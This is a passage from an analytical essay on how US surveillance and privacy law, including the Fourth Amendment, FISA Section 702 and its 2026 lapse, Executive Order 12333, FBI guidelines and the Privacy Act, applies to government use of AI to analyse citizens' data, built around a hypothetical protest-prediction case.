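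Just Security objects that each agency decides for itself what "substantial" means and whether a dataset reveals a pattern of life, and that the framework never names location data as a category. The criticism of the thresholds is fair, because it is unclear whether 10,000 people is a substantial volume or whether the answer depends on the size of the dataset, which might cover 20,000 people or 200 million. But the definition is broad enough that it would be hard to honestly exclude the data in the first test case, in which an agency buys phone locations to predict who will attend a protest. Those locations help predict future acts and show people assembling.

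The larger weakness is in the safeguards themselves. Before buying sensitive data, an agency must identify a mission need, check its legal authority, look for ways to mask identities, and judge whether the data's value likely outweighs the risks the agency can't reduce. The agency's head, or a suitably senior delegate, must approve the purchase and document the decision, but nobody outside the agency has to agree. CyberScoop's *Top spy official releases principles on intel agency use of info* (2024) reported that when the framework came out, a prominent critic in Congress complained that it didn't address what kinds of information agencies may or may not obtain.

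It contains one flat prohibition that matters for protesters, which bars agencies from using purchased data to take adverse action against someone "based solely on" the exercise of constitutional rights. The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably, because an official who cites a risk of violence at the protest has a second reason. The official could also argue that putting a name on a list isn't an adverse action.

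The U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) shows how one military service applies these terms. It sorts datasets into five tiers using words such as "negligible", "moderate" and "large", without giving numbers. Persistent location data from inside the United States goes in the top tier, as does data about people exercising their rights, and analysts need approval before they query it. The memorandum treats public social media posts under a person's real name as not sensitive. That makes sense for a single post, but less so when a model can read a person's whole history of posts and infer views that the person never stated. The ODNI framework tells agencies to consider what a dataset reveals in combination with other information, and to review new uses, but again leaves the judgement to them.

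### Can analysis itself be a search?

The best argument that analysing data an agency obtained lawfully could still be a search comes from *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had followed a car by GPS for 28 days. Five justices, in two separate opinions, concluded that tracking the car for so long invaded the driver's privacy, even though anyone on the street could have seen it on any one of its trips. Following a car for weeks used to take so many officers that people could reasonably assume nobody was doing it. Lawyers call this argument the mosaic theory, because many small facts that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect individually can add up to a picture that it does protect.

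The reasoning applies easily to AI. In *Carpenter*, the Court worried that police could cheaply and easily reconstruct anyone's movements, and an AI model allows an agency to reconstruct people's opinions similarly. Reading the messages of a million people would once have taken thousands of analysts, and people who post under their own names have reasonably assumed that no official would study everything they wrote.

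There are several obstacles to requiring a warrant for analysis, however. In *Jones* and *Carpenter*, the justices objected to the government's gathering of a long record. Similarly, in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police used a thermal imager to detect heat coming from a house, and the Court treated the measurement as the search, not the conclusion that the police drew from it.

*Chatrie* may have made the mosaic theory both less necessary and harder to extend. It's less necessary for phone locations because two hours of location data is now protected on its own. It's harder to extend because Kagan's reasoning denied that Fourth Amendment protection depends on how much information the government obtains. She also repeated an old rule that a search is lawful or unlawful when it starts, whatever it turns up. If quantity doesn't matter, it is hard to explain why reading ten thousand public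 posts is a search when reading one isn't. Kagan mocked the line-drawing that a time limit on location data would require (would the clock reset after six hours?), and a judge could ask similar questions about posts. But she also warned of a "virtual panopticon", and a future majority could build on that passage.

Gorsuch's approach offers another way to treat analysis as a search, even when the data was lawfully collected. He defines a search as looking through something in order to find something, and he counted the officers' examination of the data Google had sent them as a separate search. But he was writing only for himself, and his rule protects only a person's own papers and effects. In a related ruling, *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court treated queries of stored foreign-intelligence intercepts as separate events that must themselves be reasonable under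 the Fourth Amendment. Those intercepts were private messages, however, and public posts have no comparable protection.

### The protest list

In the first test case, the agency would find its use of phone locations hardest to defend. To compel a company to produce them for a criminal investigation, it would need a warrant, and it shouldn't be able to get one, because a plan to attend a lawful protest is not evidence of a crime. Buying the locations would therefore give the agency data that a judge should refuse it. That makes this a good case for anyone who wants the courts to treat purchases as searches. Kagan named protest marches and political rallies among the events that police could monitor with such data.

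The agency would answer that protests take place on public streets. The Court held in *United States v. Knotts* (1983) that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads, but Kagan distinguished that case partly because phones also go into private places. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* doubts that courts will protect people inside a church or clinic while letting the government track everyone who walks in and out. The agency's answer also has a practical problem, because an analyst trying to identify the owner of a phone at a protest would often follow the phone to where it is kept overnight, and the Court has protected the inside of a home even against tracking by a simple radio beeper.

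An intelligence agency could also argue that the usual warrant rule does not apply because it covers searches for evidence of a crime, and the agency is looking for something else. The agency would still have to show that the search was reasonable, but if the argument succeeded, no judge would have to approve the search in advance.

Other kinds of purchased data have less protection. Alito listed bank records, Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments as information still covered by the third-party doctrine. Some of these records reveal more about a person's politics than a phone's location does, since a donation record names the cause. Kagan's opinion suggests that emails, documents, photographs and calendars kept on a company's servers would be protected, and the law firm Paul, Weiss expects lawsuits over how much further the ruling reaches. Courts already disagree about police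 requests for the names of everyone who searched for a particular term, with Colorado's supreme court requiring a warrant and Pennsylvania's not requiring one.

Public posts have the least protection. If a court ruled that an agency needed a warrant to analyse purchased data, the agency could delete the phone locations and have the model use only the posts. The list would probably be less accurate and include more people who had no intention of protesting. But under existing case law, a judge would probably find that no search had taken place.

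## How far do intelligence oversight rules reach AI analysis?

An intelligence agency must follow the rules that govern its work even when no court would find that it had conducted a search. The main ones are two parts of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a presidential order, a Pentagon manual and the attorney general's guidelines for the FBI. They mostly control when an agency may collect information about US persons, how long it may keep that information and who may see it.

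| Rule | Trigger | Approval | Main protection for US persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISA Title I (1978) | Wiretaps and similar surveillance for foreign intelligence, mostly inside the United States | The attorney general, then a judge, for each target | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent |
| FISA Section 702 (2008, repealed in June 2026) | Collecting foreigners' messages with the help of American companies | A judge, once a year, for the whole programme | No targeting of US persons; limits on keeping and searching their messages |
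| Executive Order 12333 (1981) | Intelligence work outside FISA, mostly overseas | Agency officials; the attorney general for the most intrusive methods | Rules that each agency writes and the attorney general approves |
| Manual 5240.01 (2016) | A defence intelligence unit receives information about a US person | Usually the unit itself | The information must serve an authorised mission and fit a listed category |
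| Attorney general's guidelines (2008) | The FBI looks into a person, group or threat | An agent or supervisor, depending on the step | No investigation solely to monitor First Amendment activity |

### Court orders for individual targets

In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups it regards as a security threat, but the Court left open the requirements for wiretapping foreign powers. Congress set those requirements in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Under Title I, the attorney general approves each application and a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court) reviews it, normally hearing only from the government. In the application, the government must explain why the target is a foreign power or its agent, what communications it wants and how it will limit what it gathers about US persons, according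 to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

The standard is stricter for US persons. Broadly, a US person counts as an agent of a foreign power only for knowingly taking part in activity such as espionage or international terrorism, and the judge can't base that finding solely on activity that the First Amendment protects. Title I therefore protects a peaceful protester's phone calls well. It doesn't cover the first test case, because an agency that buys location data and reads public posts isn't wiretapping anyone.

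### Section 702 and the Americans it sweeps in

Section 702 covered foreigners abroad whose messages passed through American companies. Each year the FISA Court approved the categories of intelligence the government could seek and the procedures it had to follow. The National Security Agency (NSA) chose individual targets without court approval, and by 2025 it had nearly 350,000, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. An analyst only had to expect a target to possess, receive or communicate foreign intelligence on an approved subject.

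Agencies could not target a US person or anyone inside the United States, or target a foreigner as a pretext for reaching a particular person in the country. But when an American emailed a target, the agency got the email. This is called incidental collection, and the NSA has refused to estimate how much of it there is.

Two kinds of rule protect the Americans whose messages end up in the database. Minimisation rules limit how long an agency keeps information about them and who may see it. Query rules limit searches of what the agency already holds. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out a three-part standard, under which the person running a query must intend to retrieve foreign intelligence, have a specific factual basis for expecting to find it, and tailor the query to avoid retrieving other material.

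Searching for an American brings extra requirements. An FBI employee must write down the factual basis and, unless a life may be at risk, get approval from a supervisor or attorney first. NSA analysts need approval from their general counsel's office to search message contents. The FBI also can't search the data solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions.

None of this requires a warrant. The FISA Court judges queries as part of the whole programme and does not ask whether each one satisfies the Fourth Amendment by itself. But in *Hasbajrami*, an appeals court treated queries as separate Fourth Amendment events. A federal district court then held that querying Section 702 data for a US person is itself a search that presumptively needs a warrant, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* explains. The case went back up on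 appeal.

### How Section 702 lapsed without stopping

Congress had always given Section 702 an expiry date. In April 2026 the House passed a three-year extension, but the bill included an unrelated ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency, which complicated its passage in the Senate (Nextgov, *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension*, 2026). Negotiators still seemed to be moving towards a deal in early June. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats who usually support the programme refused to renew it (Michigan Public, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026). A procedural vote had already failed in the Senate on 5 June, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 12 June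 all of FISA's Title VII, including Section 702, was automatically repealed.

Collection continued anyway because the 2008 law that created Section 702 keeps existing orders and directives in force until they expire, and the FISA Court had approved new certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). A company that ignores a valid directive faces a fine of at least $250,000 a day. Yahoo tried this in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had lapsed, but the FISA Court ordered it to comply. The March approval is still classified, so the public knows of it through lawmakers, congressional aides and three unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026).

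Congress had not renewed the law by late November. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before then, while Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed renewal without major reforms.

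If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a Title I order for each target after 17 March 2027. For 350,000 targets, that would mean almost a thousand orders a day, so most of this surveillance would have to stop or move elsewhere. In June, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order could do only so much, because most wiretapping inside the country must follow FISA's procedures. But the order could move more collection overseas, where no court supervises it.

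### Americans abroad

The same repeal removed Sections 703 to 705, which protected Americans outside the country and received little attention in the public argument. Section 703 required a FISA Court order to target an American abroad when the collection took place in the United States. Section 704 required an order for collection overseas if the method would have needed a warrant at home. In both cases the judge had to find probable cause that the American was a foreign power or its agent, or worked for a foreign power. Section 705 let the government combine these applications or coordinate them with other FISA orders.

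Orders under Sections 703 and 704 last at most 90 days, so any in force on 12 June should have expired by mid-September. Collection inside the United States will often still need an order under another part of FISA. For collection overseas, the main remaining rule is the pre-2008 one in Executive Order 12333, which lets the attorney general approve surveillance after finding probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The attorney general, a member of the president's cabinet, therefore now makes the decision a judge used to make about whether to tap an American student's phone on a German network in Berlin. The Fourth Amendment still requires such surveillance to be reasonable, but a federal appeals court held in 2008 that it doesn't require a warrant for searches of Americans abroad.

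### Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's manual

Unlike Section 702, which required a target, Executive Order 12333 permits bulk collection. Just Security describes one programme under the order that recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and stored the recordings for 30 days. The order defines foreign intelligence to include information about the activities of "foreign persons", which could cover ordinary personal matters such as a Canadian's holiday plans. If an American is on the other end of a call, the agency's own minimisation rules apply, and no court reviews those rules.

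The order bars agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the United States for the purpose of learning about US persons' domestic activities. A separate clause bars covert action meant to influence domestic politics. The collection rule may not settle the first test case, because an agency could argue that running a new query on data it already holds isn't collection.

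Whether that argument works for the military depends on manual 5240.01, which applies the order to the Pentagon's intelligence units, including the NSA. Under the manual, information is collected once it is "received by a Defense Intelligence Component, whether or not it is retained", so messages count as collected when they arrive, before any person or model has read them. This is stricter than the 1982 version, under which electronic data counted as collected only once someone had processed it into intelligible form, so an agency could store large numbers of unread messages and maintain that it had collected nothing.

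A drawback of the stricter definition is that collection happens on arrival, so a model that reads the messages three years later collects nothing new. The manual has detailed procedures for collecting information, keeping it, sharing it and using intrusive methods such as physical searches, but no separate procedure for analysis. Its retention rules do instruct staff to tailor their searches to the mission and to document why they are looking for US persons in data that nobody has yet evaluated.

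The definition also has exceptions that are hard to apply to AI. It excludes information that "only momentarily passes through a computer system", as well as web pages that an employee views but doesn't copy, save or use in some manner. Suppose a model reads a million public posts, flags ten people as likely protesters and discards the rest. The unit has collected information about those ten people, but it would probably claim that it collected nothing about the others, even though the model used their posts to rule them out.

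### The FBI's guidelines

The FBI is the agency most likely to seek information about a domestic protest, and it has the loosest rules on when it can start looking. Attorney General Michael Mukasey's 2008 guidelines let agents open an "assessment" without factual evidence of wrongdoing if it has an authorised purpose, such as preventing a crime. During an assessment, agents can read public posts, search government records, use commercial databases, follow people in public and recruit informants. A preliminary investigation requires some information or allegation of a possible crime or threat. A full investigation requires specific facts and lets agents use every lawful method, including wiretaps if a judge approves.

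These guidelines also authorise the FBI to analyse threats and trends outside any particular investigation. In 1975 Attorney General Levi had opposed speculative research by the Bureau into political activities. His successors have partly kept to his position, since the 2008 guidelines forbid investigating people solely to monitor their exercise of First Amendment rights. But an agent worried about vandalism at a march has another purpose, and a model can scan everyone who might attend to look for vandals.

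### Is it a query when a model reads everything?

FISA defined a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" stored communications of or concerning US persons. An analyst who types a protester's email address has clearly run a query, and the safeguards on searches for Americans apply. The analyst could instead ask a model who in the database is organising a protest. Just Security points out that the model matches meaning rather than exact words, so it can find someone whose messages never contain the word "protest", without anyone entering that person's name.

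The article concludes that a model can avoid the limits on accessing particular Americans' data by accessing every American's data. This seems right about the extra approvals and records, which are required only when a search term refers to a US person. It is less clear that such a search escapes the rules altogether. The words of a prompt are arguably "terms", and the three-part standard covers nearly all queries of raw data for investigation or analysis, including those that name nobody. A prompt that has a model search everyone's messages is hard to describe as reasonably tailored. If the FBI applied the standard faithfully, it would often have to reject such prompts, but if it failed to do so, auditors would have no list of Americans' names to check.

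The government has already debated whether using much simpler software counts as a new query. The FBI had a tool that let users pick an investigation from a menu, see everyone who had communicated with its targets, and select a participant to read that person's messages. Because users didn't type a name, this looked like sorting the results of an earlier search. The Justice Department eventually concluded that each selection was a new query, with the participant's account as the search term, and the FBI switched the tool off in early 2025. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the department lacked the historical data to tell whether past queries had been proper.

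The FBI, NSA and CIA had meanwhile each been using a similar tool, according to press reports summarised in the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). In its March 2026 opinion, the FISA Court reportedly told agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools" to comply with the query rules. The American Prospect (2026) takes that phrase from unclassified government talking points quoted in the *New York Times*. The Justice Department is appealing, according to CyberScoop. The public can't read the opinion. In September, Baratta's *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (2026) reported that the 180-day deadline for releasing it had passed. EPIC, a privacy organisation, sued for a copy on 24 November.

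These rulings suggest that the court looks at what a tool does and would not exempt a chat window from the rules for lacking a search box. A language model that fetches an American's messages in response to a question does more than the menu did. But the menu had an identifiable term, the selected account. A model may draw an answer from thousands of messages without retrieving any one account, and no published ruling deals with that.

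Agents, meaning models that plan and carry out a series of steps, raise a different problem because they write their own search terms. The standard requires a person to have a purpose and a specific factual basis. If an agent searches for 500 people, the analyst who started it may not know their names, let alone have facts about each one. The FBI requires an attorney's advance approval for "batch jobs", which run many searches together, and it reported five of them between September and November 2024. An attorney could approve an agent's work in the same way, but would have to approve the names before the agent had generated them.

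Automated systems have also used data governed by looser rules to search data governed by stricter ones. An NSA system used identifiers of people targeted under Executive Order 12333 to query Section 702 data, without confirming that each query met the Section 702 standard. The government conceded that the order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA, but argued that internal policies narrowed the definition enough in practice. The court did not think the evidence fully supported this argument and demanded more.

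Summarising an entire database before anyone asks a question looks less like a query, because nobody has used a term to retrieve anything. The definition of "raw" data then matters, because the query rules apply only to raw data. The National Counterterrorism Center's procedures define it as data in roughly its original form, or processed only as far as needed to evaluate it. Summaries that sort Americans by their political views go further than that. Read literally, the definition might not cover them, and analysts could search them more freely than the original messages. A judge would probably resist a reading that gives weaker protection to more intrusively processed data, but the text does not rule it out.

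Training a model on the database is the hardest case to fit into the definition. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model predicts the text better, and it returns no messages to anyone. An analyst who later asks the model about an American may get an answer that draws on a private email. The model does not store the email as a document, so it is unclear whether the analyst has retrieved it. Congress has not addressed the use of AI on Section 702 data, and any FISA Court analysis of it remains classified.

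### Can minimisation survive inside a model?

Deletion is the simplest protection in these rules and the one that AI training weakens most. The FBI must generally remove unreviewed Section 702 data five years after the certification behind it expires. It can delete an email from a server, but it can't easily find and remove the email's effect on the weights of a model trained on it. Existing methods for removing particular material from a model can leave traces that a determined user can recover. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without the email, which costs far more than deleting a file.

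Agencies already struggle to remove information from ordinary systems. A coding error in a 2020 FBI update stopped automatic deletion, and the Bureau improperly kept about 72.4 million items. Staff opened 130,514 of them after they should have been deleted, and information from them went out in 193 reports or other disclosures. Separately, when an agency finds that a report contains data it must purge, it must recall the report from everyone who received it. In early 2025, ODNI was still investigating which other systems might contain recalled information. A model trained on old reports would be another such system, and removing the information from it would be difficult.

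An agency can avoid much of this by keeping intercepted messages out of training. The model can instead look up documents in a separate database, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If the agency deletes a document from the database, the model can no longer retrieve it, although copies may survive in saved answers and logs. The system can also record each lookup. Just Security notes that the government hasn't disclosed whether it uses this method, and that nobody has shown how well it works in this setting.

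Even then, a model could undermine the five-year limit without anyone breaking it. Agencies may keep foreign intelligence indefinitely, and a model can write a plausible justification for keeping almost anything. If it wrote one for each of those 72.4 million items, an official who spent a minute on each would need about 670 years of full-time work to check them. In practice the official would approve them in bulk. Something similar has already happened with simple automation. FBI software automatically labelled messages, and the deletion system could treat any labelled message as one a person had reviewed, which allowed the Bureau to keep it longer.

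AI could also weaken masking. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and a reader who wants the name must file a request and show a need for it. Models have identified many people from profiles with the names removed, so an analyst could skip the request and ask a model to guess who USP1 is. The agency could then act on a wrong guess before anyone noticed the error.

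### How a foreign link brings a domestic group into range

Most of these protections depend on the distinction between foreign intelligence and domestic politics. In September 2025 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which directs the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate networks behind political violence. It says the ideas driving this violence include "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity". It also tells them to investigate organisations, and Americans who live abroad or have close ties to foreign governments, citizens or foundations, if they break foreign-agent or money-laundering laws by funding or supporting such networks.

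NSPM-7 can direct investigators to look for foreign ties, though it can't change a definition in FISA or authorise a wiretap. If they find a tie, they may be able to use powers that aren't available in a purely domestic case. In November 2025 the State Department announced terrorist designations for four European groups that it linked to "antifa", a loose label for militant anti-fascists. Just Security's *Bogus “Antifa” Designations and FBI Warrantless Access to Americans’ Communications* discusses the risk that such designations could help the FBI justify reading Americans' messages without a warrant.

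A foreign member of a designated group, living abroad, can become a Section 702 target under a certification that covers terrorism. An American activist who emails that person then appears in the database through incidental collection. The FBI can search for the activist if it has specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence, and the emails to a terrorism suspect are such a fact. The search needs approval only from an FBI supervisor or attorney, whereas surveillance of the activist under Title I would require the government to persuade a judge that the activist was an agent of a foreign power.

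Under FISA, information about a US person counts as foreign intelligence only if it is *necessary* to protect against a threat such as international terrorism, while information about foreigners need only relate to that protection. In February 2025 the FISA Court refused to approve some procedures for a new programme on drug trafficking, partly because they didn't explain this stricter test to the people running queries. A month later it approved procedures with the same omission for the older programmes, reasoning that surveillance of their targets was less likely to collect irrelevant information about Americans. Staff deciding whether an activist's emails meet the stricter test may therefore have no guidance on it in the procedures themselves.

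AI makes foreign links easier to find. Almost any large movement has some members who correspond with people abroad, share posts from foreign accounts or take donations from foreign foundations. Human investigators would miss most of these ties, but a model searching all the available data could list them all in an afternoon. Many would be meaningless, but foreign governments do try to inflame American protests, and whether one of them is paying organisers is a legitimate intelligence question. To answer it with a model, an agency might examine everyone at a protest, most of whom have no foreign contact.

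### The government's case

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Section 702 "one of our nation's most effective tools" for stopping threats from abroad. Reason's *Stephen Miller and Pete Hegseth Are Wildly Misleading About Section 702* (2026) criticises his post for misdescribing what the law allows. The government says the programme contributes to over 60% of the president's daily briefing, Michigan Public reports. That figure doesn't show how much would be missing if agents needed a warrant to search the data for Americans' communications, the reform most critics want, but it suggests that the government would lose valuable intelligence if the collection ended altogether.

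An ODNI booklet bases its official account of the safeguards on the targeting, minimisation and query procedures that the FISA Court reviews each year. The evidence that staff follow these procedures has improved. The FBI's past searches, which included people arrested at protests and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, gave the court reason to worry in 2023. Reviews of 17 FBI divisions in 2023 and 2024 found that 171 of 19,364 queries (0.9%) broke the standard, although the rate in one division was 11.6%. Congress then required the Justice Department to audit every FBI query about a US person, and 31 of the first 4,732 queries it reported to the court failed. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, praised a "dramatic improvement" in these protections, according to The Record.

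The Brennan Center replies that the audits covered only the queries that the FBI counted, and that the filter tools kept others out of the figures. This objection is serious because nobody can calculate an error rate for searches that left no record. But the uncounted searches were not necessarily abusive, since staff may have used the tools mainly to read the messages of people who mattered to real cases.

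Defenders could also argue that a model might protect privacy. If software sorts the messages and discards the irrelevant ones, fewer officials read Americans' private correspondence, and a well-designed system can log every step more reliably than a tired analyst. Both benefits depend on how the agency sets up the system. The logs help only if someone checks them, and the present audit works because there are few searches to review. At the same 0.66% failure rate, an AI agent that ran a million searches for information about Americans would produce about 6,600 improper ones, and Justice Department lawyers would have to review all one million to find them.

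## What limits apply when civilian agencies pool citizens' records?

Most of what the federal government knows about its citizens is in the tax, benefit, health and personnel files of civilian agencies, not in intelligence databases. People supplied this information to get a pension, a job or a tax refund. The main law on what agencies may do with it is the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after Watergate and the exposure of COINTELPRO.

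The ideas behind the Act came from a government advisory committee on computers and personal records. According to Salvaggio's *The AI State is a Surveillance State* (2025), the committee warned of "dragnet" searches, in which an agency screens a whole population to find a few people with some characteristic. The first test case fits that description well. The committee also worried that officials would combine scattered records into dossiers, but noted that no technical system for doing this existed yet.

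### What the Privacy Act requires

The Privacy Act protects citizens and lawful permanent residents. It binds federal agencies and the contractors that run record systems for them. It generally doesn't cover White House offices whose only job is to advise and assist the president, according to APDU's *Primer on the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026).

Most of the duties apply to a "system of records", a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or by a number or other identifier assigned to that person. The agency must publish a notice of each system. The notice describes whose records the agency collects, why, and who outside the agency will see them (Barnes and Bernstein 2026, *How to Review a Privacy Act System of Records Notice*).

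An agency may not disclose a record from such a system to anyone, including another agency, without the person's written consent, unless one of twelve exceptions applies. One exception lets employees of the same agency see a record they need for their work, and "agency" can mean an entire department. The Justice Department's overview of the Act treats the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration as parts of one agency for this purpose. By the same logic, the officials who process green cards could pass a file to ICE, because both belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

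Another exception allows disclosure for law enforcement, but the head of the requesting agency must ask in writing and specify which records the agency wants and for what activity, which is awkward if it wants a whole database. The more convenient "routine use" exception covers any use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Each agency writes its own list of routine uses and can add to it by publishing the new use and taking comments for 30 days.

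Congress added rules on computer matching in 1988. Before two agencies compare their files, they must sign a written agreement, send it to Congress and get approval from an internal board that includes the agency's inspector general, if it has one. If the comparison suggests that someone is cheating, the agency must normally verify this independently and give the person a chance to contest it before stopping any payments. But these rules cover only matches about federal benefits, debts owed to benefit programmes, and federal staff and payroll, so they don't apply to a match meant to find people to deport or people likely to protest.

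The most important rule for protesters in the *Privacy Act of 1974* forbids an agency to maintain any record "describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment". The rule exempts records that a statute or the individual expressly authorises, and those "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". The Act defines "maintain" to include collecting and using, so the rule can cover analysis as well as storage, unlike most of the intelligence rules.

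Federal appeals courts have read the rule fairly strictly in some respects. In *Albright v. United States* (1980), the appeals court in Washington held that the rule applies even to a record outside any system of records. Courts disagree about when agencies may keep old files. The Washington court has let the FBI keep a record that was relevant to an investigation when the Bureau collected it, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held in *Garris v. FBI* (2019) that keeping the record must itself serve an authorised law enforcement activity.

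Agencies that mainly enforce criminal law can exempt their investigative files from much of the Act, and the CIA can do the same for any of its record systems. The table shows which of the Act's requirements these exemptions can cover and which still apply.

| Rule | Can a criminal investigative system opt out? |
|---|---|
| No disclosure without consent or an exception | No |
| Public notice that the system exists | No, though the notice can leave out some details |
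| No records of First Amendment activity | No, but the rule has its own law enforcement exception |
| Keep only relevant and necessary information | Yes |
| Keep records accurate enough to be fair | Yes |
| Let people see and correct their records | Yes |

A narrower exemption covers other investigative material, including some immigration files, since deportation is a civil matter. It removes people's right to see and correct their records, but agencies must still keep them accurate.

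### Why AI strains the definitions

Whether a database is a system of records depends on how officials look things up in it. In *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996), the D.C. Circuit held that the ability to retrieve records by name is not enough. The agency must retrieve them that way in practice, according to ACUS's *Privacy Act*. A commission reviewing the Act had already found this gap in the 1970s, when the Veterans Administration produced lists of names for another agency by searching on psychiatric diagnosis, age and other traits rather than by name. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026) points out that the definition also does not account for questions in ordinary language, which is how most people use a large language model.

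An agency could ask a model which writers in a folder of ten million scanned letters sound angry about deportations. Because this search doesn't use anyone's name, the folder may never become a "system of records" under the Privacy Act. In that case, the agency would need neither a public notice nor an exception to share the letters.

The gap is probably narrower than this suggests. An AI agent that finds a promising candidate will usually then search for that person by name, and a court could treat those searches as the agency's own practice. The list that the model produces also becomes a system of records once officials start looking people up in it by name.

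The Act may not cover every inference about a person, because it defines a "record" as information about an individual that contains a name or other identifier. Some appeals courts accept almost anything linked to a named person. Others require the information to be "about" the person, and the strictest require it to reflect some quality or characteristic of that person. A file entry giving someone a 78% chance of joining a protest would probably pass all three tests. But it is unclear whether a record ever exists if the model computes that figure, uses it to select whom to examine next and then discards it.

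The protection of purchased location data has a similar weakness. The data usually identifies a phone, so an agency could argue that it contains no "identifying particular assigned to the individual" until somebody works out who owns the phone. The agency could also search the data on a broker's servers and argue that the records were never under its control. Salvaggio argues that any model trained on government data is a central repository of that data. This describes the danger reasonably well, but it's hard to find an "item" of information with a name on it in a model's weights.

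Agencies are applying old notices to new models. In its privacy assessment of ChatGPT Enterprise, the Treasury Department (2026) applies an existing notice, Treasury .015, which concerns accounts on the department's computer systems. That notice suits the employees who log in, but a taxpayer whose letter an employee pasted into the chatbot would be unlikely to consult it. In *GAO Says OMB Should Give More AI Privacy Guidance*, Setty (2026) reports GAO's March 2026 conclusion that the White House budget office, which is responsible for guidance on the Act, should do more about the privacy risks of agencies' AI.

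### The order against information silos

On 20 March 2025 President Trump ordered agency heads to give officials whom he or they choose "full and prompt access" to all unclassified agency records, to find waste, fraud and abuse. *Executive Order 14243* (White House, 2025) also tells agencies to share records with each other and consolidate them. An accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (White House, 2025), extends this to data from every state programme that receives federal money.

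The order applies only as far as the law allows, so it can't override the consent rule. But the Privacy Act lets agencies keep information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or executive order, and this order sets a broad one. In May 2025 the Department of Agriculture cited the order when it told states to hand over the names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers of people who had applied for or received food stamps. Lawsuits delayed the collection, according to Trahan's office.

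The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led, carried out much of the early consolidation. Its staff sought access to Social Security, Treasury and personnel records in the first weeks of the administration. Tax returns have their own, stricter confidentiality law, but in April 2025 the Treasury agreed to let ICE ask the Internal Revenue Service for the addresses of people it was investigating for immigration crimes. A federal judge blocked this sharing in November 2025, and the government appealed.

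The government has a good basic argument for pooling records, since an agency that sees only its own files can't tell that someone is claiming the same benefit in two states, or that a pensioner has died. Musk told Fox News that the biggest vulnerability to fraud was that government databases "don't talk to each other". The order adds that sharing would cut duplication and help detect overpayments.

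POGO, a watchdog group, replies that the order goes against good data security practice and serves deportation at the expense of privacy. A pooled database is also a better target for hackers. Salvaggio argues more narrowly that fraud investigations normally start with a statistical anomaly, and that treating the anomaly as the investigation's result will produce many false accusations.

The need to catch fraud doesn't explain such broad access. The 1988 rules already let two agencies compare specific files for overpayments, and require them to check the results. Those rules are slow, and agencies can fairly complain that a harmless comparison takes months of paperwork. That would justify simplifying the procedure for fraud checks, but it is a weaker reason to give officials every unclassified record, since they could also use the records for purposes unrelated to fraud.

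### What the courts have decided

The clearest ruling so far concerns the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which holds records on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. In early 2025, OPM gave about twenty DOGE staff broad access to these records. On 20 October 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had broken the Act's limits on disclosure and its requirement to keep records secure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the plaintiffs, reported the ruling in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026).

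The government had argued that the staff were OPM employees, which would have brought them closer to the exception for people who need a record for their work. According to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026), the government also said that DOGE staff no longer had access and that OPM had found no evidence that anyone had extracted or improperly shared the plaintiffs' data. Its lawyers described the access as part of an effort to modernise the workforce. Cote replied that earlier modernisation projects had proceeded without such data, Rogelberg reported in Fortune (*Judge*, 2026).

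Cote hasn't yet decided on a remedy. She blocked the access in June 2025, about five months after it began, which was enough time for a model to read many personnel files. The plaintiffs won under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions, because the Privacy Act's remedy for unlawful sharing is money damages.

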